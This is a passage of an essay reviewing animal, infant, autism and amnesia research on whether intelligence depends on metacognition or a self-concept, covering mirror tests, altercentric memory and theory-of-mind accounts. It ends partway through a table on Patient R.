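A classroom observer might instead ask students to think aloud, then count how often they plan, check a result or change their approach. These activities are part of solving a problem, so students who solve problems well are likely to score highly. Observers may also give intelligent students credit for expressing their plans clearly.

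Measures of efficiency, by contrast, are designed to control for task performance, which also removes much of what performance shares with intelligence. Most laboratory tasks also give people no way to act on their confidence. Someone unsure about the dots couldn't look again, skip the question or ask for help. The weak correlations with IQ therefore show that people can answer such questions well while judging their answers poorly, as Joe does, but they are little evidence about problems in which people can decide what to do next.

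### Being uncertain without representing it

Looking into a tube before choosing it is one such decision. Suppose a monkey believes that food is in one of two tubes, with probability p that it is in the left one. The food is worth 10 units, and the effort of bending down to look subtracts 2. If p is at least 0.5, choosing the left tube without looking gives 10p on average, while looking first always gives 8. The monkey should therefore look if p is between 0.5 and 0.8.

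A monkey that follows this rule has to be sensitive to p, the probability that the food is on the left, but p is a fact about the tubes rather than the monkey. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that much apparent metacognition in animals involves only representations of the world. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is an extreme case. It would seek information whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, because it plans for everything it might observe, yet it doesn't represent its own thinking. Seeking information therefore doesn't logically require metacognition.

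An animal might not need to represent its own ignorance in order to seek information. In Hampton's example, a rat that knows where the food is in a maze goes straight there. A rat that doesn't know has no strong urge to go anywhere in particular, so it explores and finds out.

Rules that use an internal cue are slightly more sophisticated. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of seeking more information whenever something is hard to remember. This is "procedural" metacognition, in which an animal responds to how its memory is working without needing to think about it. The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them* adds that learned avoidance might be no simpler for a bee's brain, since the bee would still have to tell difficult trials from easy ones.

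Being sensitive to uncertainty may also help an animal learn. A failed prediction is better evidence that the rules have changed if the animal was confident in it. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) describes pairs of visual conditions in which a rat was equally accurate but waited longer for its reward in one, a sign of greater confidence. When the researchers reversed the rule for earning rewards, rats in the high-confidence condition learned better. But the pictures also differed between the conditions, so confidence may not have been the cause.

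Sensitivity to missing information is less useful when an animal has to prepare for a problem that hasn't arisen yet. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara, 2023) found that rats looked back for a signal when they needed it to time their next move. But *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (Iwasaki and Taniuchi, 2023) describes a pilot study of four rats in which a cue was removed before the rats had to use it. The rats explored no more beforehand than in a task where the cue stayed in place.

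A woman who studies a map on the wall before a long walk does what those rats did not. She isn't lost yet, so hesitation can't prompt her to look. She might follow a rule of always studying the map, but how long she should study it depends on how much of the route she will remember. She could predict this by testing herself or by recalling that she got lost last time. A friend who knew she had got lost could make the same prediction just as well. But her prediction is still about her own memory, so it is a self-model even if she doesn't get it by introspection.

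Deciding how long to think creates a harder problem. A mathematician with a deadline on Friday may be sure that a theorem is true but not know whether she can prove it in time. She needs to estimate how fast and reliably she can work on problems of this kind, which she can't work out from the probability that the theorem is true. AIXI never has to decide how long to think, because its thinking takes no time and uses no resources, but every real problem-solver has limited time.

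A fixed rule for when to give up can work for a creature that solves only one kind of problem. Someone who either solves a crossword clue within a minute or never solves it could give up on each clue after a minute, but the same rule would prevent her from ever finishing a jigsaw. She could learn a separate limit for each activity, and those limits would reflect her own abilities, as a fruit fly's willingness to cross a gap reflects its size. But she would have no learned limit for an unfamiliar kind of problem, so she would need some way to predict her progress from other experience, such as noticing that she has stopped getting closer to a solution. This is the best reason to think that general intelligence in practice requires metacognition, although she would need only a rough estimate of her own progress, not a self-concept or an autobiographical self.

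## What can children do before they have a concept of themselves?

The mathematician with a deadline can estimate her progress without using her self-concept, but she may have needed one as a child to learn to think at all. Young children can help settle this because their self-models appear at different ages. In Western samples, most children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors between 18 and 24 months. Before then, they probably learn without a self-concept.

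### From touch to "me"

When something touches a newborn's cheek, she often turns towards it and opens her mouth. This response, called rooting, helps her find the breast. *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997) compared touches from an experimenter's finger with touches from the baby's own hand. Five newborns, all less than a day old, rooted more towards the finger. A baby who touches her own cheek feels the touch in both hand and cheek, like DeGrazia's infant who touches her own foot. She could use this to tell her own touch from someone else's.

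Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, expected the same result from 27 preterm babies tested at about a month old, but found the opposite. The babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues 36% of the time when a paediatrician guided the baby's own hand to the mouth, and 25% of the time when she used her finger. The other three behaviours did not clearly differ. Rochat and Hespos had seen a similar preference for self-touch in four-week-olds, so experience may reverse the response. But if a difference in either direction counts as telling self from other, the claim that babies can do this is hard to refute. The two touches also felt different, because the baby's hand slid along the cheek while the finger tapped the corner of the mouth.

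*Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, a review by the psychologist Philippe Rochat (2019), describes other evidence of a bodily self-model in newborns. Babies in their first days watched films of another baby's face while an experimenter stroked the newborns' own cheeks with a brush. They preferred the face that was stroked in time with their own, but not if the faces were upside down. Newborns also open their mouths before their hands arrive, so they seem to predict where a movement will end, much as an animal with a forward model does.

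Touch may later help children to understand mirrors. Jeffrey Lockman and colleagues put small vibrating discs on the faces of toddlers aged about 14 months (Medical Xpress, 2024). The toddlers reached for the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one, before taking a standard mark test. Lockman thinks that babies who pull their toes or tap their fingers are gathering the experience they need to recognise themselves. The monkeys in Shanghai learned to pass the mark test in a similar way.

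At about 18 months, toddlers start to pass the mark test by touching a mark they can see only in the mirror. Robert Mitchell's objection applies to them too, since they could pass just by matching movements. But toddlers who pass are more likely to show embarrassment and to say "I", "me" and "mine", although these words generally come later, between the second and third years. This link makes passing a better sign of a self-concept in toddlers than in cleaner wrasse.

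### Mark tests in Kenya, Vanuatu and Zambia

The usual timetable for passing the mirror test comes mostly from studies in Europe and North America. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported on 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years. Only two touched the mark on their face or showed that they had noticed it. Six-year-olds can talk about themselves, so failing the test doesn't show that a child has no self-concept. The researchers suggested that the results reflect differences in how much independence adults encourage. A child who has learned to defer to adults may see a strange mark on her face and leave it alone.

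Children may also pass the mirror test later in places where they rarely see mirrors. In one comparison of infants aged 18 to 22 months, 68% passed in urban Canada and 7% in rural Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children there, aged 17 to 36 months. Only 29% passed, the youngest at 24 months, but most children were passing by the end of their third year. Those who passed were also more likely to look embarrassed or groom themselves at the mirror. This suggests that the test measures something real in Vanuatu, but it doesn't show whether the children were slower to form a self-concept or only slower to make sense of mirrors.

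The choice of test can change which children seem most self-aware. Researchers gave toddlers in Scotland, Turkey and Zambia a mirror mark test and a task in which their own bodies got in the way, as the elephants' did when they stood on the mat. The Scottish toddlers did best on the mirror test and the Zambian toddlers did best on the body task, so using only mirrors would have missed what the Zambian toddlers knew about themselves.

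### Learning about objects, causes and words

Infants learn a great deal in the year before any of them pass a mark test. Learning starts in the womb, where babies pick up some of the structure of their mother's language, as Kliesch (2025) explains in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*. Within hours of birth they prefer her voice to another woman's. At two months, they learn to kick a foot to move a mobile above the crib.

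Infants also learn about causes that have nothing to do with their own movements. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of one shape bumping into another and setting it moving. Other infants saw a version with a pause between the bump and the movement. When the infants lost interest, the researchers played each group's film backwards. This reversed the direction of motion in both films, but it reversed the apparent cause and effect only in the film without the pause. The infants who had watched that film regained more interest.

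Jenny Saffran and colleagues (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up words with no pauses between them. The infants could then tell the words from sequences that crossed the boundary between two words, apparently because they had learned which syllables tended to follow which. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley (2012) found that infants of six to nine months tend to look at the right picture when a parent names a food or body part.

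Learning to move the mobile by kicking requires at most a bodily self-model, since the baby has to connect her kicks with the mobile's movement. The experiments with films and syllables don't seem to require any self-model. An infant can therefore begin to learn about several very different subjects before she has a self-concept. But there are many problems she can't yet solve, and most children have a self-concept well before they can hold a long conversation or plan a journey, so studies of infants can't show whether those later abilities depend on it.

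### Remembering what someone else saw

Victoria Southgate, a developmental psychologist in Copenhagen, has proposed that infants' lack of a self-concept affects what they remember. She hypothesises that infants remember an event better if another person is attending to it, and that they don't yet represent their own perspective, which would otherwise compete with the other person's. She calls infants "altercentric", meaning centred on others.

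Such a bias could be useful because a baby who cannot crawl can do little with most of the things around her, while the adults she watches already know which ones matter. The bias might also explain why infants sometimes seem to anticipate the actions of people with false beliefs, although three-year-olds usually answer wrongly when researchers ask them about such beliefs. But if an object moves after the other person has stopped watching, the bias should make the infant remember it in the old place.

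Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, looked for this mistake in eight-month-olds. In an animation, a conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then dropped, revealing no ball. Infants look longer at things they don't expect, so an infant who remembered where the ball had gone should look longer if the second screen was the one that dropped. With nobody else in the scene, the infants did so, but only just.

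In the crucial version, a woman in the animation watched the ball go behind the first screen, and then a curtain hid her before the ball moved on. Now the infants looked longer when the *first* screen dropped, as if they expected the ball to be where she had last seen it. Manea and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 more infants and got the same result. The curtain probably didn't distract the infants, because they watched the ball for about 82% of its second journey whether or not the woman had been there.

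In three other versions, the woman watched the ball reach its final hiding place, and infants showed no clear expectation about where it was. These results fit the hypothesis less well, because if infants remember best what they see with someone else, they should have done very well. An unplanned analysis by Manea and colleagues suggests that infants who looked at both the woman and the ball did remember, while those who looked mainly at the ball did not. By 12 months, infants no longer made the mistake, but they had no clear expectation about either screen when the woman missed the ball's last move.

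Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested the idea again with 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds. They measured the infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. While a curtain hid a woman who had been watching an object, the object moved to a new hiding place. It then reappeared from either the new place or the old one. The nine-month-olds' pupils widened by 1.5% on average when it came out of the new place, where it really was, and by 0.1% when it came out of the old one. The *Bayes factor* for this difference was about 16, meaning the data were about 16 times as probable if there was a real difference as if there was none. Researchers usually call a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 moderate evidence for an effect, and one below a third evidence against it.

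At 18 months the pattern reversed, but only for about three-quarters of a second, and the reversal disappeared when Tebbe and colleagues averaged over the full five seconds. The older infants' gaze is more convincing evidence. Before the object reappeared, they looked towards its true location, whether or not the woman had seen it move.

Two experiments with different measures have found this mistake in infants' first year. Its disappearance fits Southgate's hypothesis, but infants also learn to crawl, walk and talk between 9 and 18 months, and any of these could change what they remember. Tebbe and colleagues gave some of the older infants a mark test but had too little data to tell whether self-recognition made a difference. Southgate had also expected the mistakes to help infants predict where the woman would reach, but they didn't.

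### Toys for the child and toys for Sven

A better test compares infants of the same age who do and don't recognise themselves. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) did this with 73 Danish infants aged about 18 months in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*. Adults remember things better if they relate to themselves, and the researchers asked whether this *self-reference effect* emerges at the same time as the self-concept.

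Each infant sat at a table with two boxes, one for the infant and one for a puppet called Sven. An experimenter held up 16 unfamiliar handmade objects, one at a time, said whether each was for the infant or for Sven, and put it in the matching box. The infants then saw a photograph of each object beside a slightly altered version. An infant who remembered nothing should look at the two pictures for equal time. The table shows the average share of looking time that infants gave to the original, along with the Bayes factor for whether this share was above 50%.

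| Infants | Objects | Time on the original | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 who passed the mark test | Their own | 52.2% | 0.96 |
| 34 who passed the mark test | Sven's | 47.6% | 0.09 |
| 37 who failed the mark test | Their own | 50.6% | 0.24 |
| 37 who failed the mark test | Sven's | 52.9% | 8.2 |

The infants who failed the mark test remembered Sven's objects but apparently not their own, while those who passed tended to remember their own better than Sven's. The two groups were almost the same age, 18.8 and 19.0 months on average, and did not differ in their ability to hold back an impulsive response, so general maturity is not an obvious explanation for the difference in memory.

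The evidence for the contrast between the groups is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 4.3. The evidence that infants who passed remembered their own objects better than Sven's is weaker, at 2.7, and it's unclear whether they remembered their own objects at all. Their result for Sven's objects is also ambiguous, because infants sometimes show memory by preferring what is new, so a share below 50% could mean they had noticed the alterations. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had not predicted that infants who failed would remember Sven's objects, although Southgate's hypothesis gives reason to expect it.

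A second experiment supports part of the result. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues ran a computer version with 82 German children aged 20 to 40 months who, according to their parents, recognised themselves in mirrors. The children remembered their own objects (Bayes factor 6.8), and there was evidence that they didn't remember Sven's. This makes it more likely that toddlers show memory by looking at what is familiar, and that the self-reference effect exists by this age. But the experiment can't show that the effect depends on self-recognition, because it included no children who lacked it.

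Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, compared 25 infants who recognised themselves with 25 who did not, at 18 months. The infants saw a ball move while a character wasn't looking. Judging by their pupils, those who recognised themselves seemed to find the difference between their own view and the character's more demanding than the others did. The gap between the groups appeared when the researchers analysed pupil size from moment to moment, but not when they compared average pupil size.

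If these results are right, a self-concept changes what a child remembers and may introduce a new difficulty. Nothing suggests that it makes memory possible or improves it overall. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues found no sign that infants who recognised themselves remembered more objects in total than those who did not.

### Does learning start with a bodily self?

Rochat accepts that children form a concept of themselves only in the second year. But he argues that from birth they experience their own body as one organised thing among others, and that they could not learn as they do without this "self-unity". Kliesch notes that some researchers instead hold that an infant's earliest sense of self includes her caregivers and that she separates herself from them only later.

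Rochat's evidence against such early confusion includes studies in which infants between two and eleven weeks old pull their heads back from a shadow that expands as if on a collision course, but not from one that would miss them. Rochat concludes that they are aware of their bodies as solid things that take up space. But an inherited tendency to withdraw from anything that expands in a certain way would produce the same behavior. The newborn who opens her mouth before her hand arrives is better evidence, because she prepares one part of her body for the movement of another.

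It's harder to show that learning *depends* on a bodily self-model. Rochat argues that it does partly because it is hard to imagine how else a child could develop, but some early learning seems to need no such model. A newborn can come to prefer her mother's voice just by hearing it often. A baby who learns to move a mobile by kicking does need some way to tell her own kicks from other events, and infants probably need something similar for much of what they learn by handling things. Ideally, researchers would compare infants who have a bodily self-model with infants who don't, but they have not identified any who don't. Even fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy bring their hands to their mouths, and open their mouths in time to meet them.

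## Does understanding other minds depend on knowing one's own?

Infants learn some things alone, but most of what an adult knows came from other people. Nobody works out arithmetic, bread-making and the rules of the road unaided. A self-model might therefore be needed for human intelligence indirectly, as this argument suggests:

1. Human general intelligence depends largely on learning from other people.
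2. Learning from other people requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and goals to others.
3. Theory of mind requires a representation of one's own mind.

Human intelligence plausibly depends on learning from others, but a creature that lived for centuries and learned by experiment might become intelligent without teachers.

The claim that such learning requires theory of mind is more doubtful. Sticklebacks learn about food from other fish, and newborns already know something of their mother's language. Theory of mind does help with some learning. If a father looks into a drawer and says "whisk" while his daughter is holding a ladle, she will think the ladle is called a whisk unless she considers what he is looking at. But she doesn't need to understand beliefs to do that. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes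 the usual test of whether children understand beliefs. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, another doll moves it to a box, and children have to say where Sally will look for it. They usually don't get this right until they are four or five, when they have already learned thousands of words from other people.

The remaining claim, that understanding others requires knowing oneself, divides philosophers and psychologists into three camps.

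### Self first, others first or neither

Gordon Gallup, who invented the mark test, argued that an animal aware of itself can use its own experience to work out what others experience. A chimpanzee that knows it can't see through a wall could infer that a rival can't either. He therefore expected species that recognise themselves in mirrors to have theory of mind, and other species to lack it. Gallup's inference is loose, because recognising a reflection requires an animal to know what it looks like, not what it sees or thinks.

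The philosopher Alvin Goldman's simulation theory describes in more detail how people might use themselves as a model. To predict how a friend will feel after missing the last train, a woman imagines missing it herself. She notices that she reacts with annoyance, which requires self-knowledge, and attributes annoyance to her friend. Robert Gordon, another simulation theorist, denies that people need to identify their own state before attributing it to someone else, so one can accept simulation without accepting that it depends on self-knowledge.

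Peter Carruthers, who doubts that animals' apparent metacognition is genuine, reverses Goldman's order. He thinks that mindreading, another name for theory of mind, evolved for understanding others, and that people learn about their own thoughts by turning it on themselves. A man who notices that he keeps glancing at the clock may conclude that he wants to leave, just as he would if he saw a guest doing it. The man also has evidence about himself that he lacks about the guest, such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. Marraffa and Meini (2024), in *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down*, explain that Carruthers applies this account only to thoughts such as beliefs and decisions. He accepts that people know what they are seeing or imagining without interpreting themselves.

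If people interpret their own thoughts, they should sometimes get them wrong without realising it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then said they chose it because it was the best made. Marraffa and Meini count such mistakes in Carruthers's favour. Theorists who think people observe some of their thoughts directly and interpret others have trouble saying when each happens. But the shoppers were wrong about *why* they preferred a pair, and they might still have known directly *that* they preferred it. Marraffa and Meini also see support for Carruthers in Southgate's hypothesis that infants attend to other people's perspectives before they represent their own.

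Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that people use separate systems to understand their own minds and other people's, so damage to one system need not affect the other. The table compares the accounts.

| | Goldman | Carruthers | Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does understanding others require knowing one's own mind?** | Yes | No, but one system does both | No |
| **Can someone have trouble reading others but judge their own thoughts normally?** | Yes | No | Yes |
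| **Does reading another mind interfere with judging one's own?** | Yes | Yes | No |

Of these accounts, only Goldman's supports the argument that intelligence needs a self-model indirectly.

### Learning whether a blindfold is see-through

An animal that hides food from a rival may understand that the rival can see, or it may have learned to be careful around open eyes. In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed a test to separate these explanations. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same apart from colour, and finds that it can see through only one. It then meets someone wearing one pair. Nothing in the wearer's appearance or behaviour shows whether she can see, so the subject has to rely on its own experience of the goggles.

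In 2011 Senju, Southgate and colleagues tested 36 infants aged 18 months using blindfolds. Half the infants learned from wearing a black blindfold that it blocked their view, and half learned that they could see through an identical-looking one. All of them then watched the same film, in which a puppet put a toy in a box in front of a woman. She put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and she uncovered her eyes. If she hadn't seen the puppet take the toy, she should reach for the box. Of the 18 infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first to where she would reach for the box, compared with 6 of the 18 who had worn the see-through one.

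Heyes suggested that the blindfold in the film may have distracted some infants more than others, so that they missed the toy's removal. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, checked for this in a similar experiment with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes learned that a white screen was either opaque or see-through at close range. They then watched a film in which a man hid behind such a screen while someone in an ape costume moved an object from one box to another and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, apes that knew the screen as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. Apes that knew it as see-through showed no preference. The two groups had paid equal attention to the object and the screen.

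The evidence from apes is still fairly limited. Seventeen apes looked at neither box during the reach, and the groups differed in how long they looked but not in where they looked first. Other laboratories have also had trouble getting people to pass the version of the test that Kano and colleagues adapted for apes.

Birds have done well on related tests. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues let ravens look through a peephole into the next room. When the ravens later heard recordings of another raven from that room, they guarded their food as if they were being watched, but only if the peephole was open. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton had earlier found that scrub-jays moved their food after another bird had watched them store it, but only if they had stolen from other birds before. The raven result is a problem for Gallup's view, since ravens fail the mark test. He could reply that ravens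 are aware of themselves in a way the test misses, but then failing the test would no longer be a reason to conclude that an animal lacks a theory of mind.

Tests on dogs gave a clearly negative result. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024), 92 pet dogs explored two tunnels of different colours, one with a transparent screen and the other with an opaque one, and could remember which was which. When they heard an experimenter chopping food out of sight, 23 of the 32 dogs in the first experiment went first to the tunnel they could see through.

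The experimenter then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket on the dog's side. The dogs were about as likely to follow her gaze when the opaque screen blocked her view as when it didn't. In the second experiment, she forbade another 60 dogs to eat two pieces of food, then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. The dogs were slower to steal when she was there than when she had left the room, but they didn't start with the piece she couldn't see. They had little reason to choose carefully, because they could usually eat both pieces and she never stopped them. Still, dogs respond to people's eyes and to visible barriers, so they may judge what people can see without drawing on what they have seen themselves.

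A subject that passes this kind of test may still not be representing its own mind. An infant who wears a blindfold may learn that the cloth blocks the view, just as she might learn that it is soft. She can then apply this fact to a blindfolded woman without recalling that she herself couldn't see. Kano and colleagues reply that the apes must at least have learned how the screen affects an observer and applied this to someone else. This supports crediting the apes with some theory of mind, but it doesn't show that they understood the observer by first identifying their own mental state.

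*Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* illustrates the difference between using one's own abilities and knowing about them. The study found that 14-month-olds who didn't grasp that one object could have two identities also showed no sign of tracking another person's beliefs about the object's identity. An infant may need to understand an object to understand someone else's mistake about it, but that is knowledge about the world rather than about herself.

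### Judging one's own answers while reading someone else

Many autistic people find it harder than others do to say what someone else is thinking or feeling. If Carruthers is right, they should also judge their own thoughts less accurately. Goldman, Nichols and Stich predicted that they wouldn't. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020), Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues tested these predictions with 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents. The participants were about 13 on average, and the two groups had similar IQs, both slightly above 100.

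The children picked the lighter of two blue patches, or the one with more dots. In the explicit task, they then answered "Are you confident?" with yes or no. In the implicit task, they chose a triangle or a circle instead. Choosing "yes" or the triangle won 30 points if the answer was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while "no" or the circle won or lost 10. The implicit task resembles one in which monkeys bet on their answers.

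Nicholson and colleagues then gave the same tasks to 160 students. Half also listened to short phrases and chose which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind. If people use the same system to read their own minds and other people's, this extra task should make their confidence less accurate. The table shows average meta-d′, which is higher when confidence or bets are more informative.

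| Participants | Confidence question | Choice of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic children | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Autistic children | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Students with no extra task | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Students also reading a speaker's mind | 1.13 | 1.33 |

The groups were about equally good at judging the patches. After Nicholson and colleagues adjusted for this, autistic children were less accurate than non-autistic children on the confidence question but not in their choice of shape. Likewise, the extra task made the students less accurate only on the confidence question. Two other groups of adults had to say whether the speaker was male or female, and this didn't clearly affect their accuracy. But choosing between new pairs of emotion words may simply take more concentration than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female".

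The points system was also an odd way to encourage careful judgment. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would gain 6 points on average by choosing "yes" or the triangle, and 2 by choosing the cautious option. The cautious option made sense only for people who thought they were probably wrong, so a participant trying to maximise points had little reason to report ordinary doubt.

The students' results count against Nichols and Stich, but they fit both Goldman's account and Carruthers's, because anyone who reads other minds by simulation also has to identify their own states. The autistic children's results count against Goldman's prediction, but they don't rule out a different self-first account, in which difficulty identifying one's own thoughts *causes* difficulty identifying other people's. The experiments therefore suggest that understanding one's own mind and understanding others'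 share something, but they don't show which depends on the other.

Brain imaging evidence is no more decisive. Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, asked 34 students to predict whether they would remember pairs of words and, separately, whether someone else would. The two predictions activated different regions, which Li and colleagues interpret as support for separate systems. But Carruthers would also expect some differences, because a student can check her own memory by trying to recall a word but can't check someone else's that way. The scanner also couldn't measure activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, where earlier studies had found activity related to metacognition.

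The children's choice of shape matters for monkeys too. Rhesus monkeys seem to monitor their own memories, although some researchers think they can't represent what others know or believe. That would be a problem for Carruthers if the monkeys were representing their own thoughts, but he suggests that they may only be responding to a feeling. An easy decision feels good, which makes a risky bet attractive. Nicholson and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy on the two tasks, which suggests that people can bet well without judging their own thoughts. Monkeys might do the same, though bets are only part of the evidence for their metacognition. An animal that acts on its uncertainty in this way has metacognition in the broad sense, but not the kind that Carruthers ties to mindreading.

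### Autism, intelligence and self-knowledge

The lower accuracy that Nicholson and colleagues found is not a general feature of autism. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. Autistic people were moderately less accurate overall, but results varied widely, and the difference was small among adults. One of these studies, *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* (Grainger, Williams and Lind, 2016), found that autistic participants judged whether they had learned pairs of words as accurately as non-autistic participants did.

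Autistic people may even be better at judging their own accuracy on some tasks. In *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025) asked 33 autistic people with IQs of at least 90 whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were the same shape seen from different angles. The autistic participants made more mistakes than the comparison group, but their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) was higher. The raw gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was similar in the two groups, so the advantage depends heavily on how Ordin and colleagues estimated efficiency.

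Knowing one's emotions is different from knowing whether an answer is right. *Emotional self-awareness in autism* (2020) reports that autistic people had significantly poorer emotional self-awareness in 32 of the 41 studies that compared groups. However, most of the studies it reviewed relied on self-report, and a person who reports that they often can't tell what they are feeling has noticed something true about themselves. They may know themselves better than someone who is confident but wrong about their own feelings.

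None of this suggests that autistic people lack a self. The autistic children's confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and their choices of shape were about as accurate as their peers'. The experiments didn't measure their self-concept, bodily self-model or autobiographical self, and many autistic people have written detailed memoirs. The results do show that someone can have an average or high IQ while being less accurate than their peers at one kind of explicit judgment about their own thoughts. Researchers chose participants with IQs in this range, so the studies can't show how often the two go together.

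Results from the same children bear on whether learning from others requires theory of mind. When Nicholson and colleagues showed them films of triangles that seemed to trick or persuade each other, the autistic children scored 46% for describing what the triangles were thinking, against 70% for the others. Yet they had learned enough language and general reasoning, much of it presumably from other people, to match the others on IQ tests. People can evidently learn a great deal from others without being especially good at reading their minds, at least as these tests measure it. The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so a low score may partly reflect a mismatch between the child and the people who designed the test.

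## How much intelligence survives when self-awareness is damaged?

Brain injuries can damage self-knowledge much more than autism does. They can erase a person's memories of their own life, or leave someone convinced that they have lost no abilities when they have lost several.

### Intelligence without a remembered past

In 1981, when he was about 30, a Canadian man known as K.C. crashed his motorcycle. The crash destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that people need to form memories of events. Afterwards he could not relive anything that had happened to him or imagine anything that might happen to him.

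*Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) reports that K.C. had an IQ of 88, and scored 99 on a shorter IQ test in 2003. The average is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. On a memory test with the same scale, he scored 61, lower than about 99% of people. His language, working memory and executive functions, such as controlling attention and switching between tasks, were intact. He could also work out what other people were thinking and feeling, so understanding others doesn't seem to require remembering one's own similar experiences.

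Other cases resemble K.C.'s. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* describes nine people with amnesia whose intelligence averaged 0.87 standard deviations above the norm, equivalent to an IQ of about 113.

Psychologists distinguish *episodic memory*, the memory of particular experiences, from *semantic memory*, the memory of facts. In an interview about his childhood, K.C. scored 16 out of 21 for facts but only 2 out of 9 for events. He had lost most of his autobiographical self, but he still knew some facts about his life.

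K.C. also kept an up-to-date self-concept. He had been an outgoing thrill-seeker, but the accident left him quiet and reserved. More than ten years later, he could remember nothing he had done since the accident, but he could rate himself on a list of personality traits. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that his ratings matched his mother's view of his present personality, not his former one.

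*Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest and who could not recall a single thing he had ever done. Klein and his colleagues twice asked him to rate his own traits. His answers were consistent and agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. Yet he did not know the year of his birth, and he could not accurately describe his daughter's personality, although they lived together.

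Klein concludes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other facts, in a store unusually resistant to damage. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that D.B. may not have needed such a store. To decide whether he was independent, he could have imagined facing a problem and noticed whether he felt inclined to solve it himself. This would explain why he couldn't rate his daughter's traits, since imagining a problem would reveal his own inclinations, not hers. On either explanation, D.B. could still represent what he was like.

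D.B.'s case is weaker evidence about intelligence than K.C.'s. Juskenaite and colleagues say only that D.B.'s general intelligence seemed to be preserved, and they give no score. He had also lost some general knowledge, and told Klein's team that the British discovered America in 1812.

After a heart attack at 43, an Italian house painter called SG lost part of his self-concept and could not remember any event from his life, or even what his job was. He relearned many facts about himself but described his condition as "a new me". Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, asked him whether various adjectives described him or a television presenter, then tested his memory for the adjectives. Healthy people, and two patients with other brain injuries, remembered more of the adjectives they had judged about themselves.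 SG did not, and he was also less certain than healthy people about which traits he had.

SG nevertheless scored normally on tests of completing abstract patterns and ignoring distracting words, and on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. His case suggests that an adult can reason and plan with a weakened self-concept and almost no memory of their past. But he could still rate his own personality, so his self-concept had not disappeared.

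These test scores overstate the range of problems people with amnesia can solve, because an IQ test consists of short problems that don't require remembering answers from the day before. D.A., another of the patients Davidson and colleagues describe, had an IQ of 117 but had to give up his professional career after an infection damaged his memory. K.C. made no new close friends in the three decades after his accident.

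Amnesia affects memories of oneself and memories of everything else together, so these cases can't show whether the patients failed because they had lost their autobiographical selves or because they had lost other memories. A lawyer who forgets what a client told her this morning will soon have trouble doing her job, even if none of it was about her.

### The man who should have lost his self-awareness

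Some neuroscientists have proposed that self-awareness depends on the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Patient R, also known as Roger, is a strong test of these proposals because a viral infection at age 28 destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and much of his medial prefrontal cortex. The infection also destroyed his hippocampus and left him with severe amnesia.

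*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports a long series of tests that a patient took in his fifties.

| What they tested | What R did |
|---|---|
| Telling his own touch from another person's | Found the experimenter's tickling more intense than his own |
| Judging how far he controlled a box on a screen | Gave ratings like those of healthy people |
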